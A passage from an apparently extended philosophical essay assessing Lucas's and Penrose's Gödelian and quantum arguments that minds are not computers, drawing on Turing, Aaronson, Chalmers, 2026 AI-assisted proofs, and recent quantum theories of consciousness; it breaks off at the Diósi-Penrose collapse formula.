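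Lucas's defenders can point out that a Gödel sentence is a claim about whole numbers, whereas Whiteley's sentence is about what Lucas can say. But this difference holds only if Lucas isn't a machine, which is what he set out to prove. If he were a machine, his assertions would be the output of some program, and "this program never prints this sentence" is also a claim about whole numbers.

Lucas might also believe the sentence without asserting it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hofstadter denied this, and the philosophers Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against him. The dispute matters little, because the subject of McCullough's experiment with the lights is in the same position even when the belief is unspoken.

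### Penrose's problem with oracle machines

Late in *Shadows of the Mind*, as Copeland points out, Penrose admits that his arguments also work against *oracle machines* "almost without change". The arguments would therefore exempt human minds from the limits of these machines as well as those of computers. An oracle machine is a Turing machine connected to a black box that gives the values of some uncomputable function. If the box answers every halting question about Turing machines, the oracle machine can do things no computer can. But it has its own halting problem, which takes a stronger box to solve, and each stronger machine has the same limitation.

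If the argument shows that mathematicians are not Turing machines, it also shows that they are not Turing machines with an oracle that solves the halting problem, or with any stronger oracle. Penrose called this conclusion "rather alarming" and said he wouldn't blame readers who stopped believing him at that point. As a way out, he suggested that minds might not be able to answer every halting question, and that the physics behind them might be "just different" from any oracle machine.

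Copeland replies that this doesn't help. Whatever questions minds can answer, a black box containing the answers could be connected to a Turing machine. The result would be another oracle machine, and the argument applies to it as well. By allowing that minds can't settle every halting question, Penrose also loses Gödel's own argument from his theorem to the superiority of minds, which assumed that people can in principle settle every question.

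Lucas was happy to conclude that no science can fully explain the human mind. Penrose wants a scientific theory of the mind, so this conclusion is a serious problem for him. An argument that exempts minds from the limits of *every* describable mechanism also rules out the mechanism he hopes to find.

### Holding machines to a stricter standard

Turing's halting theorem applies only to machines that never give a wrong answer. In a 1948 report quoted by Copeland, Turing wrote that a machine must sometimes fail to answer if "one is not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result". He had put the point more bluntly in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

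Without that condition, an ordinary program can eventually give the right answer to every halting question. When asked whether a machine ever stops, the program prints "runs for ever" and then starts simulating the machine. If the simulated machine stops, the program prints "correction: it stops". It changes its answer at most once. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because nobody can tell in general whether the current answer is the last one.

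Mathematicians also publish answers and sometimes withdraw them. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this episode to argue against Penrose's claim that mathematicians are sound.

Penrose had an answer, and to his credit he applied it to robots as well as people. Mathematicians and mathematical robots both make mistakes, he wrote, but they can correct them by their own standards of "unassailable truth", and his argument concerns only what meets those standards. McDermott thought this too vague, and there are at least two ways to read it:

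- An unassailable claim might be one that competent mathematicians now accept without reservation. Kempe's theorem met that test for eleven years on the strength of a bad proof, so we can't assume that everything unassailable in this sense has been properly established.
- It might be a claim that will survive all future correction. Human mathematics could well be sound in this sense. But the program that guesses and corrects itself is sound in the same sense, and no formal system can list all its final answers, because a machine that could list them could compute the halting function. The program is still an ordinary Turing machine.

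On the second reading, mathematicians could be machines and still be right in the long run about things that no formal system can prove.

Part of the confusion comes from the saying that machines never make mistakes. Turing distinguished *errors of functioning*, where a part breaks, from *errors of conclusion*, where a machine that is working properly produces a falsehood. A computer can follow its program flawlessly and still print "0 = 1", just as a person can be wrong even if every neuron obeys the laws of physics. A program that generalises from experience, as people do, should occasionally be wrong for the same reason they are.

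In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to Penrose, Aaronson used himself as a counterexample to the idea that people can simply see which formal systems are consistent. He said he has to "fumble around and use trial and error". He is very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and standard set theory seems consistent to him too, but he has no idea whether it remains so with an added axiom asserting that a certain enormous kind of infinity exists (a "rank-into-rank cardinal"). Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a program that makes these guesses by whatever fallible process he uses.

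Defenders of the argument also credit the idealised human with other people's successes. The philosopher David Coder objected in 1969 that most people can't follow Gödel's theorem, so Lucas had shown at best that a few logicians are not machines. Lucas replied that the rest of us aren't machines either, and that this is just more obvious with logicians. His reply is reasonable if all human minds work in basically the same way. But when a computer fails a test, we don't credit it with the success of a more capable computer built on the same principles.

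### The argument from evolution

At the same 2016 meeting, Penrose surprised Aaronson by proposing to drop the argument from Gödel's theorem and rely instead on the evolutionary argument from his 1996 reply. That argument was that natural selection gave us a general, non-algorithmic understanding, not an algorithm for mathematics. In Aaronson's account, Penrose said that such an algorithm wouldn't have helped our ancestors escape from sabre-toothed tigers.

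Aaronson answered that arguments of the form "this couldn't possibly have evolved" have a poor record in biology. He also joked that if theorem-proving had to compete with more useful abilities, we would expect an obsession with it only in a tiny subset of "mutants, freaks, and genetic oddballs", and implied that this is what we see.

The joke doesn't weaken Penrose's argument much, since he also thinks that mathematics is a by-product of something more useful. But he doesn't apply his test to uncomputable understanding. Our ancestors faced a limited number of problems, and as far as we know, none of them required uncomputable physics. Ancestors with a computable form of understanding that handled tigers, tools and neighbours just as well would have left just as many descendants, so selection couldn't have favoured the uncomputable form.

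Penrose could reply that if nature contains an uncomputable process, evolution might have used it in brains because it was the easiest thing to build from cells, with extra mathematical ability as a by-product. That is possible, but the case then depends on finding the process, and the need to survive predators such as tigers adds no support.

### Microtubules in carrots

Penrose and Hameroff suggest that the process might happen in microtubules, the protein tubes that carry material inside cells, hold cells in shape, and form the hairs and tails that some cells swim with. Litt and colleagues point out that these tubes occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, and that their distribution in neurons is unexceptional. They ask whether we should therefore believe that carrots and rutabagas carry out quantum computation, or are conscious.

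The carrots alone don't refute Orch OR. The same materials can do very different things when arranged differently, as carbon does in pencils and diamonds. Plants have electrical signals too, and no one concludes from this that electrical signals have nothing to do with thought. Neuroscientists can explain why not, because they can say what neurons and their connections do that a carrot's cells don't. Hameroff's use of the word "orchestrated" implies a similar explanation, but Litt and colleagues complain that nobody had supplied one, or explained how species come to differ in their abilities.

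For contrast, they describe spindle neurons, unusually large cells that seem to be involved in self-control and in noticing one's own errors. At the time, anatomists knew of these cells only in humans and great apes, which are better than other animals at such tasks. Anatomists have since found them in whales, elephants and macaques, so the example is weaker than it was in 2006. But it still shows what an explanation would look like, in which a physical difference between species accompanies a difference in their abilities.

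Chimpanzee neurons also contain microtubules, yet no chimpanzee has followed a proof of Gödel's theorem, so the presence of microtubules can't explain the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons and how they connect, which ordinary neuroscience studies, are likelier explanations. A defender can reply that understanding requires both microtubules and a large, well-connected brain. But understanding also requires oxygen, and nobody thinks oxygen explains mathematics. Defenders still need separate evidence that microtubules do more than keep the cell running.

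### What computers proved in 2026

For most of the history of this debate, defenders could point to everyday experience, in which computers calculated and mathematicians had ideas. Turing had warned against relying on such experience. He observed that people who say a machine will never do X usually offer no support for the claim and are generalising from the machines they have seen. One of his examples of X was to "do something really new".

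The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was widely considered the most important open problem in mathematics. One form of it concerns an estimate of how many primes there are up to a number n, which treats each whole number x as having a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Up to a million, the estimate is 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 in this example.

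On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and no other, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

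Two of those checkers have been proved never to accept a false proof, but this guarantee is "relative to set theory", which can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A mathematician who trusts the certificate therefore relies on an assumption that the software can't prove from within, and most mathematicians can't give a much better justification for it than Aaronson's "seems consistent too". So people and computers relied on the same unproved assumption in the most famous proof of the year.

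Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude's work for months, and doubts that current AI could have managed without him. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that, by Alpöge's account, he first worked in a simpler setting and then moved the search to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion. A defender could therefore say that the uncomputable ingredient came from Alpöge.

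That is harder to say about OpenAI's results of October 2026. There were hundreds, and most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written, and said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", which sounds a lot like doing something new.

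Computers have also proved limits on computation. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables can be calculated efficiently, but theorists had conjectured since the 1970s that permanents can't be, at least using only addition and multiplication. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of this on the same day in November, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). So the ability to recognise what a class of machines can't do isn't unique to people.

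None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose if we take their arguments literally. Their Gödelian claim is about the truths that a given system can *never* prove, and they never claimed that a computer couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof is in a formal system, so a program that listed every possible proof in order of length would have found one without any insight, given enough time. The events of 2026 therefore don't change what logicians had already concluded about the Gödelian claim.

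But few people ever found that claim convincing on its logic alone. It also relied on the impression that mathematicians see things computers can't. To support that impression now, defenders would have to name a kind of mathematical question that people answer reliably and computers don't, and they have not done so. They could correctly point out that the models learned from human mathematical writing, so the models don't show how mathematical ability could arise from nothing. Human mathematicians learn from the same books, though, and the question was whether computation can do mathematics, wherever the training came from.

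The new systems also look more like Turing's fallible machine than Lucas's infallible one. They produce arguments that may be wrong, and a checker or a reader catches the errors. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed to be retracted, but none with certificates had. A 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, appeared the same day. Torres records that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

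### Proofs without understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that these results fall short of proof in the sense that matters. Historically, they say, someone who proved a theorem generally had to understand the ideas that make it true and could share them with others. Readers of such a proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because in principle they can check it all themselves. Nobody can do that with Alpöge's library. It has no accompanying paper to explain it, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

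*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) takes an older definition from David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. This definition doesn't mention a reader, and the library is as good a proof as any under it.

Mathematicians want more than Hilbert's definition requires. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász also defends the human ability to understand mathematics, but he welcomes additions to public knowledge whether they come from people, AI or both together. De Toffoli and Duede may well be right about what mathematics is for.

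However, their reply doesn't rescue the claim that minds can do something computers can't. Suppose that in 2030 someone distils the 17 million lines into 300 readable pages. By De Toffoli and Duede's standard, the result would only then become a proof, although nothing about the computation of 2026 would have changed. If a result can become a proof years later because people have come to understand it, then whether it counts as a proof doesn't show what the computer was able to do.

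Human mathematicians also don't currently understand the proof. Either there was some understanding in the collaboration between Alpöge and Claude that found it, or understanding is less important to discovering mathematics than Penrose supposed.

The claim has moved from what minds can do to what they understand, and "understand" has two meanings. One is an ability. Someone who understands a proof can explain it, adapt it and repair it when it breaks. We can test for this by asking questions, as Turing pointed out examiners already do in oral examinations to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Moshkovitz, stuck on the Unique Games paper, asked OpenAI's model Astra for a clear statement of what one of its main components achieved, and Aaronson quotes her saying that it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper. One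 good answer is evidence of this ability, though weaker evidence than a full examination would give.

The other meaning is the feeling of seeing why something is true. If a computer can pass any examination and the remaining difference is that nothing *feels* clear to it, the argument is now about experience, and Gödel's theorem is no more relevant to the feeling of insight than to any other experience. Aaronson described this change of subject in 2016. When the computer says that it sees what the axioms of arithmetic are about, the defender answers that you *really* see it, with your mind's eye. Aaronson asked why the defender would then talk about arithmetic at all, rather than the taste of a fresh strawberry.

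Penrose himself thinks a computer's lack of understanding would show in its answers if someone questioned it for long enough. His claim is bolder and easier to test than one about feelings alone, and the mathematics of 2026 counts against it.

### Conscious beings instead of humans

Penrose could fairly object to the word "human" in the charge that his argument assumes human specialness. He allows that a device people build might think if it uses the right physics. Lucas likewise said that we might one day create something out of silicon with a mind of its own. Both distinguish conscious beings from computers, and neither view rules out minds in chimpanzees, octopuses or extraterrestrials.

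This means they don't favour their own species, but the Gödelian argument still has the same gap. Applying it to octopuses would require showing that a conscious octopus, given enough time and teaching, would escape the limits on formal systems. Nobody has shown this for any being, and calling a being conscious doesn't show it.

Arguments from experience are less open to this charge, because I can know that I am in pain without exempting myself from any theorem. They assume human specialness only if they set a stricter test for machines than for other people. Turing found an example in a 1949 lecture by the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to *be* the machine,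 and that the same is true of other people. He noted that we normally follow the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

A good answer to Turing is that other people have brains like mine and grew up much as I did, so my own experience is some evidence of theirs and rather weaker evidence of a computer's. Someone who doubts machine experience for this reason has independent evidence and isn't assuming human specialness. But the reason doesn't particularly support a quantum account of the mind, because other people resemble me in their blood supply and synapses just as much as in their microtubules.

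The charge also doesn't apply to anyone who claims that brains use quantum computation to do some task faster. That claim is about what an organ does, and experiments can test it. The same is true of Penrose's physical proposal, apart from the argument that led him to it. Aaronson admires Penrose as virtually the only sceptic about AI who has tried to name a physical property that would make brains different from all existing computers. He contrasts this with the philosopher John Searle's appeal to the brain's "biological causal powers", which he compares to explaining a sleeping pill's effect by its sedative virtue. If physicists found that objective reduction occurs in neurons and affects thought in a way no computer could reproduce, there would be independent evidence for the exemption, which there isn't now.

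## Treating two unknowns as one

Someone who argues from experience doesn't need Gödel's theorem but still has to explain why quantum physics is involved. Often the only reason given is that both subjects are puzzling. Nobody knows how brains produce experience, and physicists don't agree on what happens when someone measures a quantum system. People who argue this way assume that one discovery will settle both questions.

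### Two separate questions

In 2025 the journal *Nature* asked researchers who work with quantum mechanics what they think the theory describes, and more than 1,100 replied. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36% thought that the wavefunction, the mathematical object that holds the weights of a superposition, represents something real. Another 47% considered it just a useful tool, and 8% thought it describes subjective beliefs about experiments. Respondents split evenly, 45% to 45%, on whether there is a boundary between quantum and classical objects. They also chose the account of quantum mechanics they found most convincing:

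| Account | Share of respondents | What happens to a superposition when someone measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | It gives way to one definite result, and the account leaves open how |
| Information-based | 17% | Somebody's information changes |
| Many worlds | 15% | It never collapses, and each outcome occurs in its own branch of reality |
| Bohmian | 7% | It never collapses, and the particles had definite positions all along |
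| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | It collapses by itself, with no need for an observer |

Only about a quarter of respondents thought that their own choice was actually correct.

Penrose's objective reduction is a kind of spontaneous collapse. A survey can't settle the question, and three-quarters of the respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum theory one day, as Penrose does. But if the many-worlds or the Bohmian account is right, superpositions never collapse. Physicists would then have solved the measurement puzzle without finding anything that could produce experience in the way Orch OR requires.

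Stephen Hawking, who had worked with Penrose on black holes, suspected that the only link between consciousness and quantum gravity was that both are mysterious. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) quotes his summary of the argument, which was that both are mysteries, "so they must be related".

This criticism is unfair to Penrose, who gives a reason for the link. He needs uncomputable physics, and he looks for it where he thinks quantum mechanics "goes wrong". In the same interview he calls his argument "very roundabout" and says people tend not to follow it. But his reason depends on understanding being uncomputable, which the Gödelian arguments don't establish. Physics may well be incomplete, and we may well lack a theory of experience, but without that claim we can't infer anything about one from the other.

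### Chalmers's extra-ingredient test

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers jokingly called this way of thinking the "Law of Minimization of Mystery". His objection is based on how scientists usually explain things, which is by finding the mechanism that does a particular job. To explain the gene, biologists had to find what stores hereditary information and passes it on. Once they knew that DNA does this, it made no sense to ask why DNA is also a gene. Scientists can explain how people tell colours apart, or report what they see, in the same way. But when they have explained everything the brain does, we can still ask why doing it feels like anything.

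Chalmers calls this the *hard problem* and thinks solving it requires an extra ingredient. He tests any proposed ingredient by asking why *that* should give rise to experience. The biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had suggested that groups of brain cells combine the colour and shape of an object by oscillating in step, 35 to 75 times a second. If they were right, we would know how the brain combines information, but not why the result comes with an experience. Replacing the oscillations with collapsing superpositions doesn't help, because we can ask the same question about those. When Chalmers reviewed *Shadows of the Mind*, he found that neither computation nor quantum processes in microtubules looked "appreciably better off" than the other as a source of consciousness.

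Quantum physics has unusual properties, such as randomness and correlations between distant particles. Chalmers allows that these might help explain how people make random choices or integrate information. But those are things a brain does, and the hard problem is why they come with experience.

Uncomputable physics doesn't explain consciousness any better. Aaronson said in his 2016 talk that a device that solves the halting problem seems just as "robotic" as a Turing machine, and asked whether consciousness really becomes less mysterious if we give the brain "a big hardware upgrade".

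Chalmers argues that no physical theory could pass his test, because we can coherently imagine any physical process occurring without experience. The test therefore doesn't refute quantum accounts or favour neural ones. But people turned to quantum physics because neurons didn't seem able to explain experience, and that reason no longer holds if quantum processes can't explain it either.

Some philosophers reject the test because they think that experience just is a brain process and that the apparent gap arises because we have two ways of thinking about the same thing. If they are right, the brain needs no extra ingredient, quantum or otherwise.

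More recent quantum theories have the same difficulty. Ma and Wang (2026) reviewed three groups of them in *Quantum theories of consciousness* and found that none fully explains how its quantum process leads to experience. They ask, for instance, which collapses in microtubules would correspond to the redness of red. Another theory, based on the spins of phosphorus nuclei, needs what they call a "double-jump". It must explain how the spins affect neurons, and then how neurons produce experience, which is the problem other theories started with.

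Some physicists have instead used consciousness to explain quantum mechanics. Eugene Wigner suggested that a conscious observer makes the wavefunction collapse. Penrose thinks this makes no sense. In *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, Allori and Bricmont (2025) retell Penrose's example of a lifeless planet whose atmosphere is in a superposition because it depends on tiny quantum events. A rocket photographs the planet and sends the picture to Earth. If conscious observation causes collapse, the planet gets one definite atmosphere only when someone on Earth looks at the picture.

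Even if Wigner were right, his theory would take experience for granted and use it to explain a quantum process, as Chalmers points out, so it couldn't explain where experience comes from. His theory isn't needed to explain measurement either. Allori and Bricmont note that the Bohmian account gives the same predictions as textbook quantum mechanics while treating measurement as an ordinary physical interaction.

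### From "unexplained" to "inexplicable"

A different mistake is to treat the lack of a classical explanation of experience so far as proof that none is possible. This mistake doesn't require a second mystery.

The lack of success is evidence, but it may be very weak evidence. Suppose we start by giving a 1% chance to the idea that minds depend on quantum physics. If they do, classical explanations were certain to fail. If they don't, there might still be a 90% chance that nobody would have succeeded yet, because the problem is hard. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, minds would then be quantum in 10, and classical explanations would have failed in all 10. They would also have failed in 891 of the other 990. Minds are quantum in 10 of these 901 worlds with a record of failure like ours, so the failure raises the probability from 1% to about 1.1%.

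The result depends mostly on how surprising the failure would be if minds were not quantum:

| Chance of failure so far if minds are not quantum | Probability that minds are quantum, given the failure |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% |

To reach even odds, we would have to be almost certain that scientists would have explained experience by now if it didn't depend on quantum physics. Few people who take the hard problem seriously would say that. If Chalmers is right that no purely physical account can explain experience, classical explanations would fail whether or not experience depends on quantum physics, so their failure leaves the probability at 1%.

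The 1% and the 90% are invented, and a reader can substitute other numbers. If the starting probability is 20%, for instance, the same failure raises it only to 21.7%.

Physicists have sometimes proved that classical physics cannot explain something. Niels Bohr in 1911 and Hendrika van Leeuwen in 1919 showed that, in classical physics, the magnetic effects of the moving charges in a body at a steady temperature cancel out exactly. Ordinary fridge magnets are therefore evidence for quantum physics. The proof didn't depend on how long people had been trying to explain magnets. A similar proof that classical physics cannot explain experience would be a strong argument for quantum minds, and the arguments about unity and causal power below are attempts to provide one.

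### Light, life and experience

Joining two puzzles can be good science. In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out that electric and magnetic forces should travel together as waves, at a speed he could calculate from electrical measurements. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had made those measurements in 1856, measuring the charge in a jar first by its electric force and then by its magnetic effect as it flowed away. Their result implied a speed of about 311,000 kilometres per second, close to the 315,000 or so that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light using a spinning toothed wheel. Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

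Weber and Kohlrausch hadn't used light in their experiment, and the speed could have come out a thousand times larger or smaller. A match to within about 1% would have been an extraordinary coincidence if light had nothing to do with electricity. The theory also implied that other waves of the same kind should exist, and Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s.

One theory that solves two puzzles is simpler than two separate theories, but only if it does solve both. Maxwell could point to a quantity that people had measured independently in optics and in electromagnetism. The closest equivalent in Orch OR is the time between collapses. Ma and Wang report that Hameroff and Penrose originally set this to 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, and then calculated how many protein units would have to be in superposition. Since 2014, Hameroff and Penrose have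 also used a rate of ten million collapses a second, based on reported vibrations in microtubules. Because they took the original figure from the brain rhythm, its agreement with that rhythm doesn't confirm the theory.

Critics of the idea that minds are quantum often compare it with *vitalism*, the belief that living things contain a vital spirit because no physical mechanism could do what they do. Biologists later found the mechanisms, and people stopped believing in the spirit. If the comparison holds, experience is also ordinary biology that we don't yet understand.

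Chalmers thinks this is a poor parallel. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform functions such as reproduction and adaptive behaviour, so finding mechanisms that do answered their doubt. Someone puzzled by experience can accept that physical mechanisms perform every function of the brain and still wonder why there is experience. Vital spirit was also only a hypothesis, which biologists could drop once they no longer needed it, whereas experience is what we are trying to explain.

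Chalmers is right about experience, but the comparison with vitalism fits Penrose's argument from mathematics. Penrose doubts that any computable mechanism could perform a particular function, recognising mathematical truths. A computable mechanism that did would resolve his doubt, just as biochemistry resolved the vitalists' doubts.

Chalmers draws a different lesson from Maxwell's work. Nineteenth-century physicists couldn't explain electromagnetism mechanically, so they began treating electric charge and electromagnetic forces as fundamental. Chalmers suggests treating experience as fundamental too, with new laws that connect it to physical processes. Defenders of quantum minds can accept this, but they must then explain why the new laws should apply to quantum processes in particular.

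### Entanglement and the unity of experience

The neuroscientist Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, offers such an explanation. He knows that people mock quantum theories of consciousness as two mysteries explaining each other. His answer is that quantum physics has exactly the property that experience requires and classical physics lacks, namely wholes that are more than a collection of parts. He also reviews laboratory evidence, but his main argument is theoretical:

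1. At any moment, a person experiences many things together, such as the colour and shape of an apple, as parts of one experience.
2. Conscious brain states have effects as conscious states, which is how they could have evolved.
3. In classical physics, the behaviour of any large object follows entirely from its parts acting on their neighbours, so the whole has no effects of its own.
4. An entangled quantum state is a whole that we can't reduce to its parts, and experiments confirm its effects.
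5. So the physical basis of a unified experience is an entangled quantum state.

Wiest combines this with *panprotopsychism*, the view that the basic ingredients of matter have properties that aren't experiences themselves but can make up experiences in the right arrangement. He responds to the extra-ingredient test by adding the ingredient as a basic law. Philosophers have long asked how countless tiny mental properties could merge into one mind, and Wiest answers that entanglement merges them.

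Wiest illustrates step 3 with a tornado. Anyone who could track every molecule of air could predict everything the wind does without mentioning a tornado, so he concludes that the tornado is only a name for a pattern. The physicist Max Tegmark had argued that classical physics has wholes too. The vibration of a guitar string, for example, involves the whole string at once, and we can describe it as a single wave instead of as many moving pieces. Wiest replies that we can always describe the pieces instead.

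A classical brain state can have effects and evolve by natural selection, even though we could describe all its parts without mentioning the whole. The same is true of a heart. We could describe every molecule in it without mentioning hearts, but hearts still pump blood, and natural selection still favoured animals with good ones.

Wiest takes a better reply from William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist. James wrote that "entire brain" is only our name for many molecules, and that a name can't be the physical counterpart of a real state of mind. A heart counts as one thing because we find it useful to group its cells together, but the parts of my experience occur together without anyone having to group them.

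This reply assumes that a unified experience must have a physical basis that is unified in the same way. A phone stores a photograph as charges scattered across a chip, and the photograph still shows a single scene. Wiest could fairly answer that it shows a single scene only to a viewer, and that experience has no further viewer inside the head. Nobody knows how scattered activity in neurons could add up to one experience, or how an entangled state could be an experience, except by assuming a law under which entangled states are experiences.

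Entanglement may also be the wrong kind of unity. Suppose one qubit represents colour, with 1 for red and 0 for green, and another represents shape, with 1 for round and 0 for square. The state $|11\rangle$ represents a red, round apple, but its qubits aren't entangled, because each has a definite state. In the entangled state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, neither the colour nor the shape is definite. People who see an apple experience a definite colour and a definite shape together.

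Wiest places the experience at the moment of collapse, when the entangled state might become $|11\rangle$. The colour and shape are then definite but no longer entangled with each other. He points out that collapse leaves other entanglement in the system and creates a new pattern of it. He could also say that red and round belong together because a single event settled both. That theory would be coherent, but the unity would come from the event, and he would need a separate reason to think that things settled together are experienced together.

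Supporters of many worlds can keep the link between entanglement and unity without any collapse. In one such proposal, a moment of experience occurs when a superposition *forms*, and the extent of the entanglement limits how rich the experience can be. Part of the motivation is that tying experience to collapse creates problems with relativity. If a collapse produced experience in every entangled particle at once, someone connected to one particle could feel the moment at which a colleague measured another. The two could then use Morse code to communicate faster than light, which relativity forbids. If only the particle measured first had the experience, observers moving at different speeds could disagree about which particle that was.

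This version suggests an experiment in which researchers entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer and ask whether the person's experience becomes richer. They would also need to try a connection that carried the same signals without entanglement, since any new input to the brain might change what the person feels. Nobody can build either connection yet.

Chalmers raised another worry about theories of this kind. On some accounts of quantum mechanics, the whole universe is one entangled system, so it isn't clear why there are separate minds. Wiest replies that brains organise their entanglements so that the irrelevant ones cancel out. If so, the brain's organisation determines where one mind ends and another begins, and a classical theory could appeal to that organisation too.

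Ma and Wang consider Wiest's proposal an important step because it offers a definite principle connecting the physics to the unity of experience. They add that it relies on substantial metaphysical assumptions and leaves largely open why experiences have the particular qualities they do.

### Whether classical physics leaves experience without effects

Georgiev (2025), in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, argues that a classical brain could not produce experiences that do anything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

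1. In classical physics, the present state of a brain and its surroundings determines everything the brain will do.
2. If the brain *produces* experience, then experience is something extra that doesn't appear in the equations.
3. So the brain would do exactly the same things whether or not it produced experience.
4. So experience would have no effects, and natural selection could not have favoured it.
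5. But experience does have effects, and it evolved because it was useful.
6. So the brain is not a classical system that produces experience.

Georgiev explains step 3 as a subtraction between two calculations, one of how the brain's particles move if they produce experience and one of how they move if they don't. The result is always zero because the equations are the same in both cases.

The argument is valid, but one can accept its conclusion either by saying that the brain isn't classical or by saying that it doesn't *produce* experience, because experience and brain activity are the same thing. On the second view, a pain has effects for the same reason that the corresponding brain activity does. Georgiev accepts this second option, and his comparison of the two views lists experience as "causally effective" in a classical brain that is identical with the mind. So the need for experience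 to have effects gives no reason to prefer quantum physics.

Quantum physics doesn't help much either if we keep the idea that brains produce experience. We can repeat Georgiev's subtraction with probabilities. Suppose quantum mechanics gives a 70% chance that a certain synapse will release its chemical signal. If the chance is 70% with or without experience, the difference is again zero. If experience raises the chance to 80%, the probability quantum mechanics gives is wrong.

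A defender could say that experience selects each outcome while keeping the overall frequency at 70%. Georgiev agrees that we can't rule this out in advance, but he rejects it because we don't consciously choose which synapse releases its signal. He prefers to identify experience with the quantum state itself. On that view, wanting to raise an arm is part of the state that determines the probabilities, so it affects what happens. But this again works because experience and the physical state are the same thing, which could equally be true of a classical brain.

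Georgiev and Wiest disagree about whether Orch OR solves the problem. Georgiev says that in Orch OR collapses cause experience, not the reverse, so experience has no effects. Wiest answers that conscious states are physical states with a mental side, and that in our universe the two always occur together. He concedes that we may still be able to imagine the physical state without the experience.

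One of Georgiev's other reasons for preferring quantum physics is that he thinks free will is impossible if everything we do is determined in advance. Allori and Bricmont reply that chance doesn't give us control. If there were a 40% chance that they would write one sentence and a 60% chance that they would write another, the future would be open, but which sentence they wrote still wouldn't be up to them.

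Another reason is privacy, since nobody else can observe my experiences and I can't fully convey them in words. Georgiev argues that everything in classical physics is observable in principle, whereas no measurement can reveal an unknown quantum state completely. This similarity is real, and it is more specific than both subjects being mysterious. But an experimenter who has prepared a qubit can tell someone else its exact state by writing $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, while a person who knows what red looks like can't write down anything that would tell a blind colleague.

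## The physics the argument needs and what has been measured in brains

Georgiev's case for quantum minds uses existing quantum mechanics. Penrose needs physics beyond it, because in the existing theory changes are computable and results are random. He therefore looks for an uncomputable process in collapse, where the theory predicts results well but physicists disagree about what actually happens.

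### When a superposition should collapse

Penrose's reason for expecting collapse doesn't involve minds. In general relativity, mass bends spacetime, so an object in a superposition of two places should put spacetime into a superposition of two shapes. Quantum mechanics describes how a state changes as time passes, and Penrose argued that the passage of time has no single meaning across two differently bent spacetimes. He concluded that such a superposition is unstable and settles into one alternative by itself. The physicist Lajos Diósi reached the same estimate of its lifetime by asking how precisely anyone could measure a gravitational field. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, give the formula as

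$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}, \qquad E_G = \frac{G}{2}\iint \frac{\delta\rho(\mathbf r)\,\delta\rho(\mathbf r')}{|\mathbf r-\mathbf r'|}\,d^3r\,d^3r'$$

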